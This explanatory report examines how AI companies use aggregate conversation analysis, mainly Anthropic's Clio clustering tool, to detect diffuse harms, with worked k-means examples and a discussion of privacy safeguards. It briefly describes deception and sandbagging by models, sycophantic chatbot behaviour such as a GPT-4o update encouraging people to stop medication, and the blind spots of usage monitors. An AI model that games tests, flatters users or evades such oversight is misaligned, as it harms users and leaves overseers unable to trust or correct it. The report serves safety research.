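# Aggregate usage analysis for detecting population-level harms from deployed AI

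## Harms that show only across many conversations

Aggregate usage analysis is the study of patterns and rates across many conversations with an AI system, rather than individual cases. The companies that run chatbots do most of it, because they hold the records. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, groups conversations by topic with a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, studied emotional use of its chatbot with MIT researchers in 2025. Companies do this analysis partly to learn what people do with AI and partly for safety. Some harms may be common across conversations but so slight in each one that nobody could recognise them without reading the records together. It is unclear whether the analysis can reveal such harms early enough for someone to correct them.

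### Diffuse harm

Diffuse harm is spread so thinly over many people that no single case stands out or proves it. For example, an assistant with 100 million users might answer well and tend to end its replies by offering to settle the next small question too. Every reply could pass review, with sound advice, a kind tone and no broken rules. If the average user brings it ten everyday decisions a week in January and eleven in December, the change is small for each person, who could attribute it to a new job or a busy autumn. Across all users, it adds up to 100 million decisions a week that people used to make without the assistant.

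Calling that change a harm requires naming an adverse outcome and examining its relation to the use of AI. Advice is often meant to change what people do, as Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, and a good assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely. In the example, the adverse outcome could be that users become slightly worse at deciding for themselves when the assistant is unavailable. Researchers have measured a similar loss in at least one profession. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced.

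The average doesn't show how the change is distributed across users. In the example, the rise is even, so no user stands out. The average would also rise from ten to eleven if 98 million users did not change and 2 million each brought fifty more decisions a week. The harm would then be concentrated, and some of those 2 million would probably stand out if anyone looked at them.

Kasirzadeh (2024) applies the same idea on a larger scale in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, caused by a single overwhelming event, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller social and ethical risks add up until they pass a critical threshold. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), on the systemic risks of incremental AI development, cites that hypothesis as related work. Li and his co-authors use "accumulative" for risks in daily use that develop through the repetition, ordering,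 persistence or feedback of a person's exchanges with AI. The invented assistant's harm is accumulative because it builds up over time and diffuse because it is spread thinly across people, but it need not end in collapse.

### Incidents, misuse and deceptive models

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, records alleged harms and near-harms in which an AI system played a part, such as a self-driving car running a red light. An incident like this is a single event with a date, a place and usually a victim. The case of the invented assistant has none of these. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 entries and named "aggregate and societal harms" as a pattern that gives editors trouble, because the effect may be spread across thousands of people and unobservable in any one of them. The editors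 do include such cases, but find them perhaps the hardest to analyse or compare.

A slow process can still end in an incident. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents that involved children. One was the death by suicide of a fourteen-year-old who had spent several months in a close relationship with a companion chatbot. They observe that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single turn crosses a safety threshold. But the case entered their collection because of the death and the reporting that followed. They include only discrete events or episodes that became public, so a hundred million people each relying on an assistant a little more would not qualify.

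Misuse, or malicious use, means using the system with the intention to cause harm. In the invented example, the users want help, the company wants to give it, and there are no malicious accounts to remove. But misuse can resemble diffuse harm in that single conversations look innocent. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's public summary of the tool, describes a network of automated accounts that generated spam to influence search engines. No individual conversation violated the usage policy, but the pattern across accounts did, and Anthropic removed the network.

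A deceptive model raises a separate concern. Bengio and colleagues define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. They also describe a related behaviour, "sandbagging", where a model performs below its ability on a test, possibly to avoid scrutiny or restrictions. Both create a gap between what testers observe and what the model can or will do. The invented assistant behaves the same way in the laboratory as in use and tells no lies, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag it.

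These categories can overlap. A deceptive model or a determined propagandist could cause diffuse harm, since the definition depends on how harm is distributed among people, not on motive. Bengio and colleagues classify risks as malicious use, malfunctions or systemic risks. The example belongs in the last group, which covers risks from the widespread deployment of capable AI, including risks to people's ability to run their own lives.

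### Why tests and single reviews miss it

The general reasons for monitoring AI systems after release apply to all kinds of harm, not only diffuse ones. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argued in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that tests before release cannot fully predict a system's effects, because risks arise from real use and from complex interactions with people and society. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US standards agency NIST after three workshops and a review of 87 papers. They note that testers work in controlled settings and that the same input can produce different outputs.

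Benchmark scores can also miss changes that affect users. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed similar. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), both NIST's profile for generative AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI make monitoring after release part of risk analysis.

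More testing of the usual sort would not reveal diffuse harm. A tester samples replies and judges whether each is acceptable. None of the invented assistant's replies is unacceptable, so testing ten million gives the same result as testing ten thousand. The change is in the user's habits, and tests before release seldom include a user whose habits could shift over a year. Li and colleagues warn against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because a sample contains no unacceptable replies. The warning applies even to multi-turn tests if the assessors label only the last answer.

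Reviewers who read real conversations after release also usually judge one exchange at a time. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that an affectionate or flattering reply may be harmless once but become harmful when it is a habit, depending partly on the person. Li and colleagues give the hypothetical example of someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and contains nothing prohibited. Over many sessions, the assistant may keep confirming the same account until the person finds it harder to consider other readings. Li and colleagues do not claim that this happens in every system.

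Even a reviewer with one person's entire history could not find the change in the example. Suppose a user's weekly number of decisions varies with a standard deviation of 3. The difference between one week in January and one in December then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2, so a true rise of 1 would not be noticeable. The average difference over 10,000 users has a standard error of 4.2 / √10,000, or about 0.04. A rise of 1 is more than twenty times that, which makes it easy to detect.

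Averaging across many users reduces only the variation that is independent from user to user. A cause that affects all users at once, such as the December holidays or a new button in the app, does not average out, however many users the analyst adds. Aggregation therefore makes small effects detectable but does not explain them.

Companies also learn of faults from complaints, sometimes quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it validating conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out that this fault was easy to share because it was widespread, easy to demonstrate and often funny, and they ask what subtler patterns might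 never go viral. Users of the invented assistant have nothing to post, because they like it and the change in any one of them is too small to notice.

### The data and the basic notions

Conversation logs are the largest source. A log holds the text of the exchange, usually with a time and an account attached, so an analyst could count the decisions each user brings to the assistant. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assesses activity logs partly as a way to track the delayed and diffuse effects of AI agents' actions. Who holds the logs varies. Stein and colleagues distinguish the developer of a model, the host that runs it and the maker of the application people use. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is all three. When people run a freely downloadable model on their own machines, hardly anyone can collect logs at scale.

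Many chat products also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which record whether a user liked a reply. The invented assistant would get good ratings, since it gives people what they ask for. Surveys can measure things that people do not type, such as how lonely they feel or how sure they are of their own judgement. Their weakness is that the people who answer may not represent all users. A participant in the NIST workshops expected users to ignore pop-up surveys or to respond only when unhappy.

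The last source is outcomes outside the chat, such as exam results, medical records or a doctor's performance with the AI switched off. In the example, the harm is the poorer choice that a user makes on a day without the assistant. The logs contain the extra decision each week, but not that choice. Akpinar and colleagues point out that measuring users' outcomes generally requires information that a company's automatic records do not contain.

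A *warning sign* is something observable in a conversation that may accompany harm but does not prove it. One example is a user writing that they cannot decide anything without asking the assistant first. The AI's behaviour can also be a warning sign, as when a chatbot presents itself as better than human company, one of eight behaviours that Akpinar and colleagues chose to track.

A *classifier* is an automated test that labels a conversation or message as showing a feature or not. In this report, it is usually a language model with written instructions. *Prevalence* is the share of users, conversations or messages that show the feature in a given period, and the choice among the three affects the figure. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI figures showing possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of users active in a week, but 0.03% of messages.

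A *baseline* is the earlier or unexposed level against which analysts compare a rate. They can't interpret a figure of eleven decisions a week until they know that it used to be ten, or that similar people without the assistant still make those choices alone. A *signal* is a pattern strong enough to justify investigation but not to establish a cause. A steady rise from ten to eleven, well outside the usual variation, would be a signal. People who monitor medicines for side effects use the word in much the same way.

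### The argument in five premises

The argument for aggregate analysis as a safeguard against diffuse harm has five premises, all of which must hold for the same harm. If each premise had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be only about 33% (0.8⁵).

1. The harm leaves a trace in data that someone holds. For the invented assistant, the trace is the growing number of decisions in the company's logs, or a decline in unaided judgement that a school or an employer could record.

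2. The instrument picks up the trace. A tool that sorts conversations only by topic might file the extra decisions under cooking, travel and work, and show no change in any of them. The analyst needs one that recognises the handing over of small decisions whatever their subject.

3. Analysts can tell the trace from noise and attribute it to the AI. They have to show that the rise exceeds ordinary variation, and that it would not have happened anyway because of the season, a change in who uses the product, or troubles that made people seek more advice from everyone.

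4. All this happens before the harm is hard to undo. If people recover their judgement within a month of relying less on the assistant, a finding after two years may still be useful. If children never form the habit of deciding for themselves, it may come too late for them.

5. Someone then acts, and the action works. The company might remove the closing offer to settle the next question. Success would mean that users decide as well without the assistant as they did before. A fall in the weekly count from eleven back to ten would not be enough to establish that.

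## Finding unexpected patterns by clustering conversations

Discovery is the search for patterns that nobody specified in advance. Software groups conversations by similarity, and an analyst reads the groups to find out what people are doing. Measurement starts from a category somebody has already thought of. For example, an analyst who suspects that people are handing small decisions to an assistant can define such a decision and count the conversations that contain one. Analysts can't count a diffuse harm that nobody has named yet, so they have to begin with discovery.

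*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, sorted every conversation into OpenAI's published list of 24 topics and also grouped the conversations without a list. OpenAI keeps its topics coarse so that they stay stable across hundreds of millions of conversations. For example, its category for seeking information covers both the meaning of a symptom and celebrity trivia. Uses particular to one country appeared only when the researchers grouped conversations without the list. OpenAI's own work on emotional use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), used a fixed list. One model summarised each conversation in a sentence, and another assigned the sentence to one of 15 topics, so a conversation that fit none of the topics would still have been placed in one of them.

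### How Clio works

Tamkin and colleagues built Clio to find unexpected patterns. It takes a random sample of conversations and processes them in a series of steps, most of which Claude carries out. As an example, suppose six people write to the invented assistant, which ends every reply by offering to settle the next small question too.

| | What the user asks | Summary of the request | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
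| A | What to cook with leftover spinach | Get a dinner idea for a leftover vegetable | (1, 1) |
| B | Whether to roast or fry a chicken | Choose a way to cook chicken | (2, 1) |
| C | Whether to answer a manager tonight or on Monday | Decide when to answer a work email | (8, 2) |
| D | How to ask a colleague to swap shifts | Word a message to a colleague | (9, 1) |
| E | Which part of Lisbon to stay in | Choose an area to stay in on a city trip | (5, 8) |
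| F | Whether to take the train or the bus to Porto | Choose transport between two cities | (6, 9) |

**Extracting facets.** A facet is one attribute of a conversation. Software can compute some facets directly, such as the number of turns. For others, a language model reads the conversation and answers a question about it. Tamkin and colleagues used a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, and questions such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The model had to answer in at most two sentences and leave out proper nouns, so the summaries don't mention Lisbon or Porto. Clio then groups the summaries rather than the conversations. The summaries omit the assistant's closing offers because the question was about the user's request.

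**Turning summaries into numbers.** An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Clio uses a freely available neural network, trained on more than a billion pairs of texts, to turn each summary into 768 numbers. These work like coordinates, so each summary becomes a point in 768-dimensional space. The table uses invented points with only two coordinates to keep the arithmetic short.

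**Clustering.** Clio then groups nearby points with k-means, a standard algorithm in which the analyst chooses the number of clusters, *k*:

1. Pick *k* starting centres, for instance *k* of the points.
2. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of its points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes cluster.

No round can increase the sum of the squared distances between each point xᵢ and the centre μᵢ of its cluster, Σ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖².

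With *k* = 3 and starting centres at A, C and D, B joins A. The two travel questions, E and F, are far from all three centres, but C is the nearest, so they join C. The centre of that cluster moves to the average of C, E and F, about (6.3, 6.3). C is now closer to D than to its own centre, so it joins D's cluster. The centres move once more, and no other point changes cluster. The final clusters are cooking (A and B), work messages (C and D) and travel (E and F), with a total squared distance of 2.5.

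The result depends on the starting points. If the centres start at A, B and C, the algorithm stops with A alone, B alone and the other four points together, for a total of 60. Each point is then already grouped with its nearest centre, so the algorithm never finds the better grouping. Analysts usually run it from several sets of starting points and keep the grouping with the lowest total.

In a real run, *k* can be many thousands. Anthropic does not publish its values because people running a network of accounts could use them to work out how much traffic they could send without forming their own cluster. Tamkin and colleagues observe that conversations lie on a continuum, so many of the borders between clusters could reasonably be drawn elsewhere.

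To title and summarise each cluster, a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside it. It writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that sets the cluster apart from its neighbours. The cluster of C and D might be named "Help write and time messages to colleagues". To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters with too few people or conversations, so in practice it would discard a cluster of two.

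Clio arranges clusters in a hierarchy because there can be thousands of them, too many to read through. It embeds their names and descriptions, divides them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then merges duplicate categories, assigns every cluster to the best parent and renames each parent to fit the clusters in it. The number of clusters changes by the same factor from each level to the next one up, (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L − 1)) for *L* levels. With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 0.1, so the levels have 1,000, 100 and 10 clusters.

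Clusters lose detail at higher levels of the hierarchy. In an example Tamkin and colleagues took from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, a player asked why a crew in an online game would want ranked matches while the top crews were online. The base cluster was about competitive gaming strategy, the next level was about gaming and sports business, and the top level was "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment".

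**Exploring the map.** Finally, Clio flattens the points into a two-dimensional map. An analyst can zoom in on an area, colour the clusters by another facet, such as language or the share of refused requests, and check how a cluster has changed over time. Analysts make discoveries at this stage, when they notice a cluster they did not expect. The smaller clusters that Tamkin and colleagues found on Claude.ai included dream interpretation, disaster preparedness and counting the letter r in "strawberry", a topic few people would have thought to list beforehand.

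### How accurate the clusters are

Tamkin and colleagues tested the process on conversations whose topics they knew. They chose 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate narrower topics within each category and then conversations about them. This produced 19,476 synthetic transcripts in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the transcripts without access to the categories, then assigned each cluster to the best-fitting category. It matched 94% of the transcripts to their original category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was above 92% in every language.

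The researchers supplied the 20 categories for the last step, so the 94% does not measure whether Clio would have found good categories by itself. They tested that separately by letting Clio build the whole hierarchy and comparing the result with the known topics. Most of the groups were sensible, but a significant share of the questions about geopolitics ended up in a cluster about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

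On another 19,488 transcripts about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute some of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both Clio's analysis and the quality of the test transcripts, and some to overlap between the categories. They also checked individual steps by hand on real conversations and found that 96% of 200 summaries were accurate. The most common error was leaving out some of the requests in a long conversation. In an average cluster, about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong.

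The method is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run of 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 for the summaries. At that rate, a company could search a million conversations every week for about $25,000 a year, so cost is unlikely to delay the discovery of a harm that develops slowly.

These tests are good evidence that Clio can sort conversations by subject, but they have little bearing on subtle harms. The synthetic transcripts differed by subject on purpose, and a conversation's subject shows in its vocabulary throughout. A reply that is slightly too flattering, or that makes one more decision for the user, has no distinctive vocabulary. Tamkin and colleagues report no test in which they planted a slight habit in the assistant's replies and checked whether Clio detected it. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”*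 (2026), Anthropic states that the published accuracy figures come from facets that describe a conversation's topic. It warns against citing them for facets in which Claude judges a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, which an analyst of diffuse harm would need most.

### What Anthropic has found with it

Anthropic's safety staff run Clio with fewer privacy restrictions, and a small number of them can trace a cluster back to accounts. They found the search-engine spam network through a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Staff also traced unusual traffic to accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Some of these users had varied their wording enough to escape a search for matching text, but Clio grouped their requests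 by meaning.

Anthropic also used Clio when it expected surprises. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer desktop, and staff ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which the model did so. Tamkin and colleagues write that the analysis helped the team refine its safeguards and act against some accounts. They give no figures and name no harm that earlier testing had missed, so it is hard to judge how much it added.

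For the 2024 US general election, Claude first picked out conversations that related even loosely to US politics, and Clio clustered them. Many clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Staff examined others more closely and removed some accounts. Most of the election-related activity they removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules already prohibited.

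Tamkin and colleagues also used the clusters to check Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. Claude rated each of 500,000 conversations for concern on a scale from 1 to 5, and they compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was r = 0.71, so each measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.5). The disagreements were more useful than the agreement because they showed where the classifiers made mistakes. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted help with their CVs, probably because CVs are full of personal details. They had also wrongly flagged programming questions related to security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play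 on sensitive themes.

This comparison could not have exposed a diffuse harm. On the concern scale, a friendly chat about books is an example of a 1, a conversation that may involve self-harm is a 4, and an explicit threat of violence is a 5. Claude would give a 1 to a helpful answer about spinach followed by an offer to choose the dessert, and the classifiers would not flag it, so both measures would indicate that nothing was wrong.

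Apart from the false alarms, nearly all of these findings are cases of misuse. Anthropic also reported in 2025 that it used Clio in investigations of malicious users. Clustering is well suited to detecting large-scale misuse because people who automate it tend to repeat themselves, and repeated requests form a dense cluster. These cases show that analyzing conversations together can reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single one, but not that it can reveal a harm to ordinary users who ask about different things.

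### A harm spread evenly over every topic

The invented assistant is a harder test. All six of its replies end with an offer to make the next decision, for example by choosing the wine, writing the email or picking the hotel. Suppose this habit gradually leads people to decide less for themselves. The clusters would still be cooking, work messages and travel, because the summaries describe only what the user requested.

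Mentioning the offer in every summary would hardly help. The extra phrase would move every point by roughly the same vector *c*, and the distance between any two points would stay the same, since ‖(x + c) − (y + c)‖ = ‖x − y‖. K-means depends only on distances, so it would return the same clusters. The cluster titles would probably not reveal the offer either, because Claude writes them to distinguish a cluster from its neighbours, and the neighbouring clusters contain the offer too. Growth could also go unnoticed, because if conversations on every topic increase by a tenth, each topic keeps the same share of a random sample.

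Clustering on a different facet, such as what the assistant does at the end of its reply, could reveal the habit. But if the summaries name the topic, as in "offered to choose a wine" and "offered to pick a hotel", they may separate into food and travel again.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, observed this tendency to group texts by subject matter. They told an instruction-following embedding model to represent 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems by their style of reasoning, but the resulting clusters were still about time, money and counting objects. The researchers did better with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, most of which people can describe in words. When they kept only the 500 features closest to "step by step reasoning", the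 groups differed in style. For example, some solutions were built on "first" and "then", and others on "so" and "since". The groups were fairly loose, and a language model given only their descriptions assigned between 55% and 75% of the solutions to the right group.

So the analyst of the invented assistant needs summaries that leave out the wine and the hotel, such as "The assistant offered to make the user's next decision". Those summaries would form a cluster that includes conversations on every topic. But an analyst who knows to ask for them already suspects the harm, and could measure it better with a yes-or-no question about each conversation than by clustering.

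Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people wanted advice about their own lives. A classifier found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sorting the conversations by topic showed where sycophancy was most common, but would not have revealed it without the classifier. Anthropic looked for sycophancy because it was already a well-known fault of chatbots.

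To leave room for surprises, the analyst could ask Claude more vaguely what, if anything, is troubling about the assistant's manner in each conversation. Anthropic warns in its appendix that a facet which requires a judgement on every conversation will get one, however little there is to go on. If asked for a criticism, Claude will find one and state it plainly, and the clusters will overstate how often things go wrong. Anthropic therefore recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable". That reduces false alarms, but a model would probably give the same answer for a polite offer to choose the wine.

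Comparing two sets of replies can reveal an evenly spread habit that no one suspected beforehand. Jiang and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, and searched for features that became more common from one generation to the next. They found that, starting with GPT-4.1, replies included a personalised offer to continue, such as "let me know if you want me to explore this". This is close to the invented assistant's habit, and the researchers had not specified it in advance.

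The comparison works because an older model without the habit provides a baseline, so it would not reveal a habit that all the models share. The method also lists differences without indicating which ones matter. The same analysis found that newer models discuss trade-offs more often, which sounds like an improvement. An analyst would still have to identify the offer as a possible cause of harm and then find out whether users respond to it by handing over more decisions. The experiment can't show whether they do, because its prompts came from a fixed set.

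### Stated limits and later tools

Tamkin and colleagues present Clio's results as leads that need checking. The model that writes the summaries can invent details or miss sarcasm, and a label can be too broad for a mixed cluster. Clio cannot reliably tell what users intend, and it has no data on what they do after the conversation. It is unsuited to finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and results for Claude may not hold for other companies' models. Most importantly for diffuse harm, they say Clio cannot prove that a pattern is absent, so an analyst who sees nothing wrong in the map has not shown that the assistant is harmless.

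Clio has been called Anthropic Insights since August 2026. Researchers now write a set of questions, and Claude answers all of them for every conversation in the sample. The tool clusters the answers to open questions and counts the answers to multiple-choice ones. Anthropic recommends the counts for estimating how common something is and the clusters for understanding what it consists of. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a difference in size between clusters may be due to chance. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

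The cluster names can make conversations sound more harmful than they are. The naming instructions favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, so that safety staff do not overlook it, and Claude tends to name a problem when asked to describe harms. As a result, a reply that merely agrees with the user can end up under "uncritical sycophancy". Someone searching the map for a subtle harm could easily take such a name as evidence of it, even when the harm is barely present in the conversations.

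The wording of a question can also distort the results. In 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers design studies with the tool. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic withheld one facet from a group at Oxford because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had distorted the clusters. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations behind the results.

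Other companies have built similar tools. Tamkin and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which identified 25 broad categories of use. *Urania* (2025) describes a system that also summarises conversations and groups them with k-means, but adds a formal privacy guarantee that Clio lacks. OpenAI regularly publishes figures on ChatGPT under the name Signals. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026, broken down by place, by use in and outside work, and by broad topic. A series of that length could reveal a gradual shift between topics, but the topic shares would not reveal a change in the assistant's manner that affected all topics equally.

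## Privacy protection and what it hides

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so a company that clusters their conversations has to make sure the results don't expose anyone. The methods for doing this also remove some of the detail an analyst would need to notice a harm.

### The four layers in Clio

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly. It covers anything that could identify a person, but also a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. Clio has four layers of protection:

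1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
2. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. It counts accounts as well because one busy person could fill a cluster alone.
3. The model that names and describes each cluster also has instructions to leave out private information.
4. Another prompted model, the auditor, reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

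Suppose a woman names the village bakery she owns and asks how to tell her staff that she has cancer. The summary might be "Write a message to employees about a serious illness", and analysts would see only a description of a cluster of many similar requests.

To test the layers, Tamkin and colleagues had the auditor score material from 5,000 conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 means the text could single out a person, a 3 means it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people, and a 5 means it is entirely general. They counted scores of 3 or higher as acceptable. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4. In a separate test on 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details, the auditor was right 98% of the time.

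These results are encouraging, but 5,000 conversations produce far fewer cluster descriptions. If there were 50, a true failure rate of about 6% could still produce no observed failures. Language models also both write and check the descriptions, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures at different stages could be correlated.

In 2026 Anthropic commissioned privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify anyone from the clusters in three research projects, giving them two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. They could not, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially, which will also hide more small clusters from researchers.

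Tests like these show only that particular attempts failed. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio's detailed descriptions make a mathematical guarantee of privacy difficult. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) cites research showing that layered safeguards without such a guarantee can leak information from individual conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack on Clio possible, but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain.

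### Planted strings

In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) measured leakage by planting identifying strings, or "canaries", in synthetic conversations and searching for them in the published summaries. Mehta generated 3,000 conversations on 24 topics, each with a 60% chance of containing a canary, such as an invented email address, phone number or unusual phrase. Software grouped the conversations into 54 clusters.

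When the summaries quoted example conversations, canaries appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any (96%). Only 51 of the 1,835 planted canaries leaked (about 3%), because each summary quoted only a few conversations. Mehta then withheld clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and had software delete text that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or canary, after which no canaries leaked.

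That zero is weak evidence of safety, because the filter targeted the same strings that the test searched for. Both would miss an identifying description in ordinary words, such as "the only vet in the village". Mehta did not test the minimum size and the filter separately. The 96% doesn't apply to Clio, which paraphrases conversations instead of quoting them.

In the experiment, a minimum cluster size reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The 22 withheld clusters had contained only 136 of the planted strings, about 7%, so they probably held about 7% of the conversations. A minimum size can therefore hide a large share of the distinct groups, including the most unusual ones, while leaving most of the traffic visible.

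### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect what an analysis publishes. The analysis adds random noise, so that any result is almost as likely with a given conversation in the data as without it. A reader of the results can then learn very little about that conversation. *Urania*, the Google system, uses the standard definition. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set E of possible results,

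Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much including one conversation can change the probability of a result, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. δ (delta) is a small extra allowance on top of that limit, often zero. When δ = 0, including a conversation can make a result at most e^ε times as likely. With ε = 0.04, that is an increase of about 4%, and with ε = 5, the result could be up to about 148 times as likely.

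For a simple count, the noise typically has a standard deviation of about √2/ε. With ε = 0.1 that is about 14, which hardly affects a count of 10,000 conversations, but a count of 10 could easily come out as 0 or 25.

Urania adds noise when it chooses the cluster centres and again when it estimates cluster sizes, and it skips clusters that seem too small. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a prepared list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the cluster's summary from the most common keywords, without access to any conversations. The privacy guarantee therefore holds even if a model fails to follow an instruction to leave out names.

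Privacy protection can remove a lot of detail. The Google researchers compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public set of chatbot conversations. Without noise, Urania covered 91% of the copy's topics. Coverage fell to 72% at the loosest privacy setting, 46% at the next and 8% at the strictest, where about 300 of 3,700 clusters remained. Even the strictest setting had a total privacy budget of about 5.

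The first tightening removed only 11% of the clusters but cut topic coverage by more than a third. The researchers suspect that the algorithm systematically excludes certain types of conversation, but they could not tell which. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for unexpected harms, because they would not know what was missing.

Language models acting as judges still preferred the private summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because the keywords kept those summaries focused. But the judges saw randomly chosen conversations, most of which would have been on common topics. When the judges scored the summaries from 1 to 5, both kinds averaged below 1.4.

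More data can make up for some of the loss, because the noise stays the same size as the counts grow. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, 2026). They could still describe about 800 clusters with a total privacy budget of at most 0.04. However, they excluded clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, and the noise kept them from precisely comparing the language people used in different categories.

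Differential privacy mainly hides small groups and rare events, so it need not prevent analysts from detecting a harm spread across most users if they already know how to count it. Suppose 40% of two million conversations end with an offer to make the user's next decision. If an analyst used a privacy budget of 0.04 on that count alone, the noise would be about 35 conversations in 800,000.

Both Google analyses apply their privacy guarantee to each conversation rather than to each person. For someone with 100 conversations in the data, a budget of 0.04 per conversation guarantees only a combined limit of 100 × 0.04 = 4, which allows their data to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 55. Razeghi protects all of a user's records together by capping each user's total contribution before adding noise. The cap also gives the heaviest users less weight, which is a drawback if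 a harm is concentrated among them.

### What a minimum size hides

Suppose a harm appears in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. A random sample of a million conversations would contain about 10 cases. With an illustrative minimum of 50 accounts per cluster, Clio would discard these cases even if it grouped them all into one cluster. But if people had 100 million conversations with the assistant each week, about 1,000 would show the harm.

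A larger sample would help. Five million conversations would contain 50 cases on average, but nearly half of such samples would contain fewer than 50. A sample of 6.5 million would contain at least 50 about 97% of the time and would cost about $3,200 to analyze at Clio's 2024 prices. The cases would still have to come from different accounts and end up in the same cluster. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to publish, so a rare harm could be hidden in a broader category.

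Analysts can count a harm directly, but only if they already know to look for it. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.002% of conversations in a sample of 250,000 contained requests that broke the company's election rules. That is about five conversations, far too few to form a cluster of 50.

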